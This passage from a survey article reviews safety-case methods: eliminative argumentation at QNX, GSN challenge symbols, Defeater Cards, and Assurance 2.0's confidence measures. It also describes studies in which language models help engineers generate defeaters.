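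The Bayesian version allowed both, and engineers could use it for sensitivity analysis. Hobbs considered GSN's lack of numbers a limitation for that reason, but also warned that such figures can suggest false precision.

Hobbs's other concern was confirmation bias. Someone who draws a GSN diagram sets out to find an argument that the system is safe, and Hobbs pointed to the Nimrod as proof of how dangerous that attitude can be. At a symposium in Brighton in 2016, Hobbs presented an experiment on whether the notation people use for a safety case influences how they structure their argument. The 2019 paper cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. But even if notation changes the structure of an argument, a researcher would have to count the faults people miss to find out whether those using GSN miss more.

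### Asking when the process had failed

For the 2018 certification, QNX kept GSN but added the defeaters that Goodenough and colleagues had described in 2013. The engineers recorded every doubt they had about the claims, the evidence and the steps between them, then tried to eliminate each one. Hobbs called this a positive use of confirmation bias. If people tend to find evidence for whatever they set out to show, a company can ask them to show that its product is unsafe.

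One problem they found concerned static analysis, an automatic check of code for mistakes. When QNX programmers submit a code change for review, they must also publish the results of this check. If the tool gives a new warning, they must declare and justify it, and the change needs an additional approval before it goes in. While preparing the earlier safety cases, the engineers had always asked whether programmers followed this process. The programmers said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer.

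In 2018 the engineers asked the programmers whether they could recall ever not following the process, and some could. Programmers always published the results when they first submitted a change, but they did not always publish new results when they altered the code at a reviewer's request. A mistake introduced during those alterations could therefore have produced a warning that nobody declared.

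Both answers were honest. People asked whether a process is being followed tend to answer for the usual case, and a few exceptions don't seem to make "yes" a lie. The second question was only about the exceptions. The programmers had worried about this one for some time, but it had seemed too minor to report as a safety problem. They could mention it in answer to the second question.

This example depends as much on good interviewing as on eliminative reasoning, because an auditor could ask the same question without drawing any defeaters. But engineers are more likely to ask it if their method requires them to write down how each claim might be false.

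The engineers found a second problem by questioning a document that QNX regularly sends to customers, which lists bugs that might affect safety and ways to work around them. They considered whether the document might be incomplete, inaccurate or late. They could not immediately rule out lateness, and when they investigated, they found that the company had not always sent it on schedule. Managers now check the timing in a quarterly review.

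The method itself contributed more when applied to fault injection, in which testers cause errors in a running system to see how it responds. QNX already tested its kernel, the core of the operating system, this way. The engineers asked whether they ran these tests often enough, whether they aimed them at the most important data, and whether the errors resembled the random ones that occur in real use. They could not eliminate the last doubt, because the artificial errors did not truly represent real ones.

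That was an undercutting defeater, because the test results could all be correct and still be weak evidence of how the kernel would handle real errors. The engineers found the problem by asking what the tests were supposed to rule out. As far as Hobbs reports, no programmer had been keeping it quiet. QNX has since made the tests more realistic.

The engineers fixed the trivial problems at once. Others needed changes to the company's processes, and for these QNX sent thirteen "concession requests" to TÜV Rheinland, which certified the product. In each request, QNX admitted that it did not fully comply with part of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, and set out a plan to comply.

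### What one certification can show

Hobbs's account is the most detailed evidence that searching for doubts finds problems in a real product. QNX had little to gain from inventing faults in its own processes, and it reported some of those it found to its certifier. But this is one company's description of its own work, by an engineer who favoured the method, with no comparison group.

The 2018 safety case was also at least the seventh for the same product. A new set of questions might have turned up something regardless of the method behind them, and some of the problems may have arisen after the 2016 case. But QNX had already looked six times, using two different notations, so another review of the same kind would probably have found less. A second team, given the same amount of time, could have settled the matter by updating the 2016 case in the usual way. Hobbs conceded that ordinary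 audits could have found all the problems described in the paper, but said that they had not.

The number of problems is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Hobbs described three, two concerning procedures and one concerning testing, and did not rank the rest. Hobbs wrote that the engineers also found faults in the design and the code, but the paper gives no example. Hobbs also wrote that the engineers eliminated most of their doubts, but the paper doesn't include how many they raised or how long they spent on them. A team that finds 20 problems by spending an hour on each of 50 doubts has done well, but the result would be less impressive if it had to examine 5,000 doubts.

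Hobbs later put the total at "25 or so" in *421*, an episode of the engineering podcast Embedded. This account is so close to one practitioner's in the 2024 interviews that the two cannot safely be counted as separate successes.

Hobbs also told podcast listeners that engineers should first draw up the argument without any evidence, and ask everyone with a stake in it whether it would convince them if the evidence existed. They should look for the evidence only after that, because people who already have a pile of test reports tend to build an argument around them. Then they should attack the evidence. For example, if it is a plan for tracking risks after the product is on sale, they can ask whether anyone has approved or used the plan, and whether the engineers know it exists.

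QNX stopped preparing a separate Bayesian version, which Hobbs said saved a significant amount of work. But in 2019 Hobbs was still discussing with Goodenough and Weinstock how to weight evidence and sub-arguments, and by 2025 Hobbs and colleagues were using Bayesian figures again for sensitivity analysis.

### An accelerator and an air traffic system

Many of the other published uses involve Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety consultancy that makes software for drawing eliminative arguments. Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce, who work there, published a practitioners' report on the method in 2020. Millet, Diemert and colleagues then described a 509-node argument about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. They called the argument medium-sized, and published it because most public examples are meant to introduce new techniques and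 contain generic claims, such as "All hazards have been identified", that bear little resemblance to those in finished industrial work.

CERN staff joined the consultants in a further study of the same system. Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation (EA)*, considered how the method could help to choose performance indicators, the measurements that managers track while a system is running. The method suits this task because a doubt that nobody can eliminate before a system starts is a good candidate for monitoring afterwards.

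Diemert and colleagues drew on Raytheon Canada's safety case for an air traffic management system. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to look up information about the aircraft. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, the software could display one aircraft's altitude as the other's, and controllers might let them fly too close together. Duplicate codes are not especially rare, so the safety case has to show that they never last longer than a tolerable number of seconds.

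One defeater is that an aircraft arriving from another airspace may already have a code that another aircraft is using. The answer is that the system will detect the duplicate and controllers will resolve it in time. The evidence for detection comes from software tests, simulations and records of past operations. The simulations are also open to doubt, because the model might not match the real system or the engineers might have simulated too few situations.

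Diemert and colleagues wrote rules instead of counting these doubts. The rules state how confident a reader may be that a doubt is gone, given the evidence so far. The researchers explained the idea with a second, simpler example, a sorting routine.

| Doubt | Evidence available | Confidence that the doubt is resolved |
|---|---|---|
| The sorting routine has a defect | Code inspection and tests | Moderate |
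| The sorting routine has a defect | Code inspection, tests and a formal proof | High |
| The simulations cover too few situations | Simulations based on real operations | Low at best |
| The simulations cover too few situations | Simulations based on real operations, and an analysis showing that they cover the identified hazardous situations | High |

In the air traffic example, the engineers did not yet have the coverage analysis in the last row, so confidence in the simulations was low. That limited confidence in every claim that depended on them. The safety case could not show with high confidence that the software would detect duplicate codes in time, and it listed the missing analysis as work to do next.

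Rules like these give credit for partial progress, which the original i|n record does not. They also put the reasoning where a reviewer can challenge it. The last rule seems generous in going straight from low to high confidence because of one document, since an analysis showing that the simulations cover every *identified* hazardous situation cannot show that they cover situations nobody has identified. Diemert and colleagues wrote that real systems almost always have some doubts left after the evidence is in, and that how to allow for them was still a research problem.

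These reports show that engineers can apply the method to large systems, but not that it finds more problems than a conventional safety case would. Many of the people who wrote them invented the method, sell services based on it or make software for it. Diemert (2026) also wrote in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that knowledge of how far practitioners have adopted any of the methods for assessing confidence is still limited.

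### A symbol for doubt in GSN

In May 2021, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) gave engineers who preferred to keep GSN an official way to draw doubts. The group consists of volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. It explained the changes in a set of slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021).

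A dashed line with an open arrowhead now represents a challenge. It can run from a claim or an item of evidence to any other part of the diagram, including the arrow that connects a claim to its support. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross over the part it defeated. Authors can also challenge a challenge. The same version added a symbol that links any step in an argument to a separate argument for trusting that step, much as Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues had proposed in 2011.

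On the podcast, Hobbs said that QNX had taken its results to the people who maintain GSN, and that they had since added doubt to the standard. Slides from that group, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, connect the new symbols to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), the group's advice to practitioners, cites the QNX paper alongside several other studies, including earlier work on a computer tool for reviewing arguments through structured dialogue, so QNX was probably one influence among several.

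The guidance includes a worked example of an argument that a team has identified all threats to a system. In the example, the team held a structured brainstorm and recorded the results in a register. The authors then raise two challenges and answer both.

| Challenge | Answer |
|---|---|
| A structured brainstorm is not a good approach | Standards recommend structured brainstorms for analysing threats |
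| Someone has found a threat that is not in the register | The threat is not realistic in the place where the system will operate |

Both answers are weaker than they look in the diagram. A standard's recommendation shows that the approach is respectable, but not that this brainstorm was thorough. The second answer dismisses one threat as unrealistic, but the brainstorm still did not record it, and nobody explains why it would not also have missed a realistic one. The top claim should now at least refer to all *realistic* threats. The notation records that somebody raised a doubt and somebody else answered it, but a reader still has to judge the answer.

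In GSN, unlike in the original form of eliminative argumentation, authors still build a positive argument first and may then add challenges to it. Besides this optional notation, the working group wanted a new definition of a safety case. It blamed part of the bias on official definitions, which typically describe a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe. The group proposed redefining a safety case as an unbiased case for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. Under that definition, a well-made safety case succeeds even if it shows that the system is not yet safe.

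The group did not fully accept Leveson's proposal, which it thought could replace one bias with another. The group suggested that colleagues ask one another "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", much as QNX's engineers had asked for exceptions instead of confirmation.

The guidance also tried to answer two complaints that practitioners were still making in the 2024 interviews. The first was that it is unclear when to stop looking for doubts. The guidance suggests applying a fixed list of guidewords to every part of the argument and stopping at the end of the list, though the search is complete only if the list is. The second complaint was that resolved doubts clutter a finished safety case. Authors can move these doubts into a side argument, which keeps the main one easy to follow and still lets an auditor see what people questioned.

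The group acknowledged that this way of arguing was "relatively immature" and lacked public examples of real-world use. The group's strongest evidence was a study of two accidents involving new technology, which concluded that challenging the safety arguments could have exposed some of the weaknesses before the accidents. As with the Nimrod, that conclusion relies on hindsight.

### Language models as a source of doubts

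A search for doubts depends on what the searchers can imagine, and people who built a system may overlook the same problems. Some researchers have therefore tried using large language models to suggest defeaters. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues tested OpenAI's recently released GPT-4 Turbo in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2023).

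They asked it 22 questions about eliminative argumentation and limited each answer to two or three lines. Two researchers who knew the method well rated every answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect).

| Type of question | Number | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as which types of defeater exist | 8 | 1.125 |
| Meaning, such as how to word a claim | 7 | 1.78 |
| Generation, such as writing a claim and a defeater for it | 7 | 1.35 |
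| All | 22 | 1.40 |

Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues compared the overall result to a grade of A. But they had tested whether the model understood the notation, which is much easier than finding what is wrong with a safety case. When asked for a claim and a rebutting defeater, the model could invent both, so "the valve will open, unless it is stuck" would have been a good answer. They had not yet given it an argument about a real system and checked whether its doubts were plausible, new or important, but planned to do so in a second phase, with an expert reviewing the results. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

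Other groups moved on to actual safety cases. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) cite two 2024 systems in which a language model suggests defeaters and people review them. One, CoDefeater, was their own, and engineers from Critical Systems Labs helped develop the other. Gohar and colleagues observe that this work focuses more on finding defeaters while engineers are first writing a safety case than on what happens to the defeaters afterwards. They also warn that a model's training may bias the doubts it raises, so engineers should record which tool they used and let reviewers consider what it might have missed.

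A model can quickly produce several hundred doubts, but somebody then has to decide which are credible, and a tired reviewer may dismiss a good one along with the rest. Researchers could measure the benefit of using a model by giving it old safety cases whose flaws came to light later, and comparing its list of doubts with one that engineers produced in the same amount of time.

### Defeater Cards

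Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters are too vague to be useful, and amount to "Unless it doesn't work". After surveying 46 papers, they drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and turned them into a one-page form, the Defeater Card. The card has fields for what part of the argument the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the engineers have dealt with it, the assumptions behind it, and any risk that remains.

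Their main example is a small drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The safety case claims that the drone reliably detects nearby hazards because it combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft. The defeater is that the sensors sometimes disagree, for example in glare or partial cloud, so the drone switches back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The safety case had assumed that several sensors are more reliable than one. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse.

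A reviewer can learn much more from the card than from a sentence beginning with "Unless", and can more easily notice a gap in the reasoning. Stopping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, the proposed remedy, should help with glare but would not correct a badly calibrated sensor. The card lists delayed manoeuvres in two of eight test flights and, elsewhere, the same problem in 15% of 100 missions, without explaining how the two figures are related. An engineer can fill in every box and still leave the doubt unresolved, and this card's status is rightly listed as open.

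Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to the drone and to a molecular program, in which DNA strands carry out logical operations, and published twelve more cards from seven systems. They have not yet studied whether other people find the cards useful, or whether reviewers catch more mistakes with them. The cards also take time to complete, and a large safety case may have hundreds of defeaters.

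Gohar and colleagues also warn about "confidence-inflating" defeaters, doubts that make an argument look well tested without seriously challenging it. Authors might list many unimportant problems that they can easily solve, or leave out or misclassify the difficult ones. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and accept that their cards do not prevent it. They suggest two things that could help: outside assessors, and software that extracts doubts from logs and records of past failures.

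In 2013, Goodenough and colleagues assumed that sensible authors would not pad an argument with trivial doubts. This was a more plausible assumption when a person had to think of each doubt. An author can now ask a language model for a hundred minor doubts, eliminate them all and leave a reviewer to find the few serious doubts among the minor ones.

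## Assurance 2.0 and indefeasible confidence, 2015 to 2026

Engineers who searched for defeaters often did not know when to stop. John Rushby of the research institute SRI International took a rule from philosophy that a safety case is good enough when the people judging it cannot imagine any new information that would change their verdict. Rushby called such a case indefeasible. He and Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, built the rule into a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers write an argument that a system is safe and record their attempts to find fault with it.

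### When to stop looking

Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have good reasons for a belief and still be right only by luck. Some philosophers then added the condition that no further truth would undermine the person's reasons.

Only somebody who knew everything could check that condition, so Rushby, in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, settled for a version people can apply. Assessors must be so sure that all doubts and objections have been answered that no new information would change their evaluation or, "more realistically", that they cannot imagine any that would.

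Someone assessing the small argument about hazards A and B might accept the case if the tests were thorough. An assessor applying Rushby's criterion would also ask what later discovery would reverse that decision. A third hazard would, so the assessor has to find out how the team looked for hazards.

An assurance case can be indefeasible even when known doubts remain. Suppose engineers design a system to survive any two faults on a mission, and past records suggest that this is enough. Three faults are still possible, but if the assessors know this and have judged the risk acceptable, a reminder of it will not change their minds.

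In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby also distinguished weak evidence from missing evidence. Running too few tests produces weak evidence, which lowers confidence by an amount that a probability can express. But more of the same tests will not help a team that has never considered some hazard and so has no evidence about it.

### A positive argument without gaps

Bloomfield and Rushby proposed their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) partly because developers saw assurance as a costly extra that came after the real work of design. They thought stricter rules would make safety cases easier to write, because free-form arguments leave writers too many choices. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022, last revised May 2024) calls this "simplicity through rigor".

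In a conventional safety case, the lower claims in a step often make the upper claim likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true. They argue that any weaker step must be missing something and so hides an unnamed doubt. They say whoever writes the case should add what is missing as an extra claim, called a side-claim. When a step covers hazards A and B, the side-claim is that there are no other hazards and that the developers have considered the two both separately and together.

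An author who cannot work out what is missing can add the claim "something missing here". No evidence supports that claim, so the gap stays visible until somebody fills it.

Authors build the argument from five kinds of step.

| Step | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The system is correct" becomes "the system meets its written requirements" |
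| Substitution | Supports a claim about one property or description with a claim about another | The tests covered the code thoroughly, so it contains no unreachable parts |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | One claim for each hazard |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | A system's failure rate from those of its components |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects evidence to a claim about what it measured | A test report shows how much of the code the tests covered |

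Bloomfield and Rushby keep specialist reasoning out of the argument and put it in a separate "theory" that the argument cites. They take an example from Michael Holloway, one of the two researchers behind the NASA study, in which a father must decide whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument has four supporting claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby ask why these four claims should be enough. They would have specialists write a theory of safe driving by young men, based on accident statistics, and the safety case would cite it and show that it applies to Tim. Experts could review the theory once and many authors could use it, but a mistake in it would spread to every case that relied on it.

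Software can check that an argument is valid, meaning that its steps fit together and every branch ends in evidence, an assumption or an accepted doubt. People must then judge whether it is sound, meaning that the evidence is good and each step really is deductive. This is difficult because an author can make a step deductive on paper just by adding the side-claim "these are all the hazards". Adding the claim lets a reviewer see the assumption and challenge it, but doesn't improve the evidence for it.

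### Weighing the evidence

The author presents evidence in two stages, stating first what it directly measured and then what this means for the system. An example from the Second World War shows how the two can differ. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes on aircraft returning from combat and found 1.73 per square foot on the fuselage but only 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to mean that the fuselage needed more armour. But the count included only aircraft that came back, so it showed where an aircraft could take damage and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes.

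To judge how strongly evidence supports a claim about the system, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which philosophers developed to describe the weight of evidence. A high probability for the claim is not enough, because the assessor may have thought it probable all along. A measure due to John Maynard Keynes compares the claim's probability before and after the assessor sees the evidence:

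log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

P(C) is the probability the assessor gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is the probability given the evidence. The measure is zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an expert goes from neutral about a claim (0.5) to confident in it (0.9). The measure is then log 1.8, or about 0.26 in base 10.

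They call this result "rather lukewarm" and suggest trying another measure. But an expert who starts with 0.5 confidence in the claim can score at most 0.30, even if the evidence proves it, so the score means little without the starting point. The statistician I. J. Good used a different measure, which came out of wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, which amounts to comparing the odds on the claim before and after seeing the evidence.

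| Change in the expert's view | Keynes's measure | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Confident (0.9) to very confident (0.99) | 0.04 | 1.04 |

In the second row, the evidence has cut the expert's doubt from 10% to 1%. This is an important change in a safety case, but its score is very low on Keynes's measure and slightly higher than the first row's on Good's. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that measures can rank evidence differently, but expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. The table suggests that the choice of measure still matters when confidence was already high before the evidence.

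Bloomfield and Rushby do not insist on numbers, and think assessors can benefit from the ideas alone. In one example, testers use a test oracle, a means of deciding whether each test result is correct. The evidence for the oracle is that it performed well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. An oracle that gets the new requirements wrong could have performed just as well on the old ones, so they give the evidence no weight. That is a little harsh, because the evidence does rule out an oracle that is bad at everything. But it is useful to ask whether the same evidence would have appeared if the claim were false, and an author looking for support may not ask this.

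Good also showed that a favourable case can count against a claim. His example has two possible worlds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and a white one. Each also has a million other birds. Somebody in one of these worlds picks a bird at random and gets a black raven. This fits the claim that all ravens are black, but it is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so Good's measure is about −1.

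The same approach helps explain why two separate lines of evidence seem to add confidence, a question Goodenough and colleagues had left open. After many successful tests, another success is expected and adds little confidence. A clean result from a different method, such as static analysis, adds the most if it would be surprising given the tests alone but expected if the claim is true.

Sceptics may doubt that experts can judge such things, since people make mistakes with probability. In one experiment, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had campaigned on social issues as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a newer interpretation, that participants were judging which description the evidence supported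 better. If so, people may weigh evidence better than they estimate probabilities. But the same habit could lead an assessor to accept a claim with two parts when the evidence supports only one, so Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence for every part.

### The search for defeaters

The authors are also supposed to attack the positive argument while they build it. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the diagram, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Somebody must later dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a specific defeater, supported by its own argument, called a subcase. The record of doubts and responses helps assessors, who may find their questions already answered. Software can hide this record from readers who want only the finished argument.

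Because there are only five kinds of step, Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could list the typical defeaters for each kind and apply the list throughout a case, perhaps automatically. They compare this search to hazard analysis, which people judge by the method's past record and the care taken in using it. People would judge a search for defeaters the same way, so an author would gain nothing by adding trivial doubts to raise the total. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby still left the details of the search to a later report, although their criterion depends heavily on the search.

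#### Countercases

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggested writing a countercase, a complete argument for the opposite of the top claim. For example, if the top claim is that a reactor's protection system is reliable enough, the countercase is an argument that it is not. A different team could write it, and might think of doubts that would not occur to the original authors. That team can look for a defeater to each claim in the safety case, and argue that doubts the authors think they have dealt with are still real.

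The countercase team has the easier job because one strong defeater is enough to undermine the safety case, much as an attacker needs only one weakness to break into a company's computers.

A countercase puts into practice much of what Leveson proposed. The value of a failed countercase depends on how hard the team tried and how much it knew. An adviser as inattentive as QinetiQ was on the Nimrod would produce a weak countercase, whose failure would reassure people without good reason. Bloomfield and Rushby also saw a risk that a wholly independent countercase would be organised so differently that its doubts would not bear on the original argument. They thought it might be more useful to argue for several related claims, such as that the system is safe in a different environment. In 2020 they described countercases as a new idea they had not yet evaluated.

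### One defeater from start to finish

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, trace the effect of a defeater on an argument about an electric light. An electrician has just installed the light, and the top claim is that it is OK. Three claims support this, namely that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK. A side-claim adds that nothing else needs considering. All four have support, so the top claim counts as true.

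A reviewer then attaches a defeater to the side-claim, stating that the three claims are not enough. The defeater has no subcase yet, but it immediately changes both the side-claim and the top claim from "true" to "unsupported".

Next, the reviewer develops the defeater into a subcase. A light that works today may fail next week, because the bulb, the switch or the wiring could be close to wearing out. Any one of these possibilities would make the defeater true.

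Somebody replies that the bulb has a long life. This is a second-level defeater, because it attacks part of the subcase for another defeater. The author marks it as the exact opposite of the claim that the bulb will soon wear out, so if either is true, the other is false. Evidence that the bulb is an LED settles the point. The claims now stand as follows.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
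| The bulb has a long life | True | It is an LED |
| The bulb is OK now but will soon wear out | False | The opposite is true |
| The switch is OK now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The wiring is OK now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated |
| The three original claims are not enough | Unsupported | Nobody has shown that any part will soon fail |
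| Nothing else needs considering | Unsupported | It faces an unresolved defeater |
| The light is OK | Unsupported | It depends on the claim above |

The reply about the bulb succeeded, but it did not change the status of the top claim. A count of eliminated doubts would have risen by one, but these rules restore the top claim only when somebody resolves the reviewer's whole objection.

If somebody refutes the defeater, the original argument stands. If somebody sustains it, for example by showing that the wiring is about to fail, the authors must change the argument or repair the light. Until they do, the top claim is treated as unsupported rather than false, because a defeater may cast doubt on a claim without disproving it. An uninvestigated doubt and a proven one therefore both leave the top claim unsupported, and a reader has to look at the defeater itself to see which it is.

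In the example, nobody formally proves the defeater, but investigating it persuades the authors that future failure is a fair concern. They redefine "OK" to mean that the light works now and will keep working for a specified time in normal use. They then split the argument into a branch about the present and a branch about the future, and move the material on wear into the second, where they now have to show that each part will last. They mark the defeater "addressed" and keep it as a comment for later readers.

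### Doubts that remain

Assurance case authors may leave a doubt in place if they justify doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby require them to consider how likely they are to be wrong about the doubt and the worst that could happen if they are. A doubt is significant if it poses too great a risk by itself, and the authors must eliminate it or reduce the risk. Minor doubts are acceptable individually, and they may stay if their number and combined risk are manageable. For example, people may have to review the warnings that a static analysis tool cannot resolve, and they may misjudge some. Ten such warnings might be acceptable when a hundred are not. Some doubts, such as warnings about coding style, are negligible even in large numbers.

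The Nimrod's project team took a similar step when it graded the fire hazard H73 "Tolerable". Considering the worst outcome would not have corrected the factual errors behind that grading. Assurance 2.0 allows a reviewer to raise a defeater against an accepted doubt, so a reviewer using it could have challenged the grading, but the method cannot ensure that anyone does so.

### Why probability comes last

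Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the NASA study found strange results because the techniques used a single calculation both to check whether an argument holds together and to measure how strongly to believe it. In the example with 21 hazards, the proof about hazard 20 is worthless, so the claim that all the hazards are under control no longer follows. An average shows only a small loss of confidence, but a logical check fails, so in Assurance 2.0 nobody calculates a probability until the authors have repaired the argument.

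After that, a numerical estimate of confidence has limited uses. It can help engineers find the weakest parts of a case, compare two arguments about the same system, and decide how much evidence they could leave out for a less critical system.

Bloomfield and Rushby have had trouble finding a good formula for calculating confidence in a safety case. At first they multiplied the confidence in the supporting claims. If four supporting claims each have 99% confidence, the claim above them gets 96%. With four supports for every claim, the figure falls to about 85% at the next level up, then 53%, then 8%. A large, well-supported safety case would therefore seem almost worthless, and removing a whole branch of evidence would raise the result. In August 2025 they added a note to their paper withdrawing their recommendation for general use of both this method and a more cautious version that adds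 up doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, instead choose a formula according to why the lower claims support the upper one. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. The claim is wrong only if both methods missed such code, so if they are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts, 5% and 10%, to get 0.5%, leaving 99.5% confidence. When the lower claims cover separate hazards, the assessor averages the confidence in them, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk.

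The assessor then multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. In the unreachable-code example, the side-claim is that testing and static analysis are different enough to count as independent. If confidence in this is 90%, the total drops to 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the second method then adds little. But under their formula it lowers confidence, because testing alone gave 95%. Even if static analysis had exactly the same blind spots as testing, the test results would be as good as before, so the total should not fall below 95%.

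The weighted average can still hide a bad result. With equal weights, twenty hazards at 95% confidence and one at 5% average about 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby state that the NASA study's counterexamples do not affect their method, because the logical check comes first. An assessor who is only 5% confident in the evidence about a hazard cannot also judge the argument sound. But the check works only if somebody notices that the evidence is bad.

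The 2024 revision of their longer report includes a different calculation, in which confidence matters more. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that an aircraft system has no fault that could cause a critical failure. A system without such faults cannot fail in that way, so there is at least a 90% chance that it never will, however many flights it makes.

This is not enough, because if regulators approved ten types of aircraft with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one to have a fault. Experience in service has to account for that possibility. The first few aircraft fly for some months, and if nothing goes wrong, their record supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next few months. Bloomfield and Rushby think this explains why aircraft certification has worked so well. The calculation needs initial confidence above 90%, and they accepted that this might be hard to reach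 with their step-by-step formulas. They expected people to decide by judging the case as a whole.

### Positive and negative arguments

Bloomfield and colleagues describe eliminative argumentation as a negative argument. It starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, lists the reasons why it might be, and refutes them. If the refutation succeeds, the system is not unsafe, which in ordinary logic means it is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues' rules and software allow such arguments. The researchers prefer a positive case tested by doubts, but acknowledge that some people find a negative one more persuasive.

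Both arguments depend on a complete list of what can go wrong. The positive argument is that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK. The negative argument is that the light is not faulty because none of those three has a fault. Neither conclusion follows if something else can go wrong, such as the power supply.

In the positive version, the side-claim states that the list is complete. This assumption is easier to overlook in a negative argument, because the work looks finished once the author has crossed off every item. A broken bulb makes a light faulty, but a light with a good bulb can still fail for another reason. Ruling out a list of faults and concluding that the light is OK is therefore a logical mistake, unless the light can be faulty only in the ways listed.

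Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their rules to prevent this mistake. If every listed reason for thinking the light faulty is false, the claim "the light is faulty" becomes unsupported, not false. Applied strictly, these rules would stop even their own short example of a negative argument from reaching its conclusion. They accept that the conclusion is legitimate when the list and the claim are equivalent, but their software does not draw it. They recommend rearranging the argument so that the author directly establishes the opposite of the claim, as the LED did for the bulb, which means giving positive evidence again.

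If both kinds of argument need the same assumption, the choice between them depends mostly on how people think. An author asked to show that a light works may list three parts and leave out the power supply. Someone asked how the light could fail may be more likely to think of it. QNX's engineers found new problems in a similar way, by asking what could be wrong with a system they had already argued was safe.

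People who write positive arguments also tend to rely on assumptions they have not noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby call these "unknown knowns", a term they borrow from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek. For example, a system may have two identical subsystems, either of which can keep it safe. The obvious argument is that at least one of them will be working. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the author must also consider what happens when both work, because they might interfere with each other.

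A list of refuted faults does not explain why a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think justified confidence requires a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. An engineer who later changes the system can use an explanation of this kind to see which reasons for its safety still hold. A list of past doubts helps less, because the change may create a danger that nobody had reason to list.

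Negative arguments can also be hard to read. The aim is to refute a claim under one defeater, establish a claim under two, and refute a claim under three, so the reader has to keep count of the defeaters. Natarajan Shankar, a colleague of Rushby's, objects to showing assessors the doubts at all because "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". Bloomfield and colleagues reply that assessors may want to know whether the developers considered other points of view.

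Bloomfield and colleagues did not test whether teams find more faults by writing positive arguments or eliminative ones. In practice, the two approaches have become more alike. Diemert and colleagues now let people writing eliminative arguments support a claim directly with smaller claims, and users of Assurance 2.0 can write any part of a case as a negative argument.

### Doubts that nobody has listed

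Even when every recorded defeater has a good answer, there may be another that nobody thought of. In both 2020 and 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that a case stops being indefeasible when "there may be doubts that we do not know about". Taken literally, this would rule out every safety case, but in practice they ask only that assessors be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

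People can meet that standard, but whether they do depends on what they know. An assessor who knows little about an aircraft can think of fewer things that might be wrong with it, so they may run out of doubts sooner than an expert. Many of the people who assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could probably have said sincerely that nothing they could imagine would change their minds. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise a related limit. Discussing the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, they wrote that their methods cannot work well without a genuine safety culture.

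One of their examples uses experts' probability estimates to support a claim about reliability. The authors list two doubts: whether the estimates are valid, and whether the experts would give the same answers again. They are not sure that these are the only doubts, so they add a third claim, labelled "other doubts". This is honest, but nobody can investigate a doubt with no content. If the authors leave it open, they can never finish the case. If they accept it as a residual doubt, they have to estimate the risk from something they have not identified.

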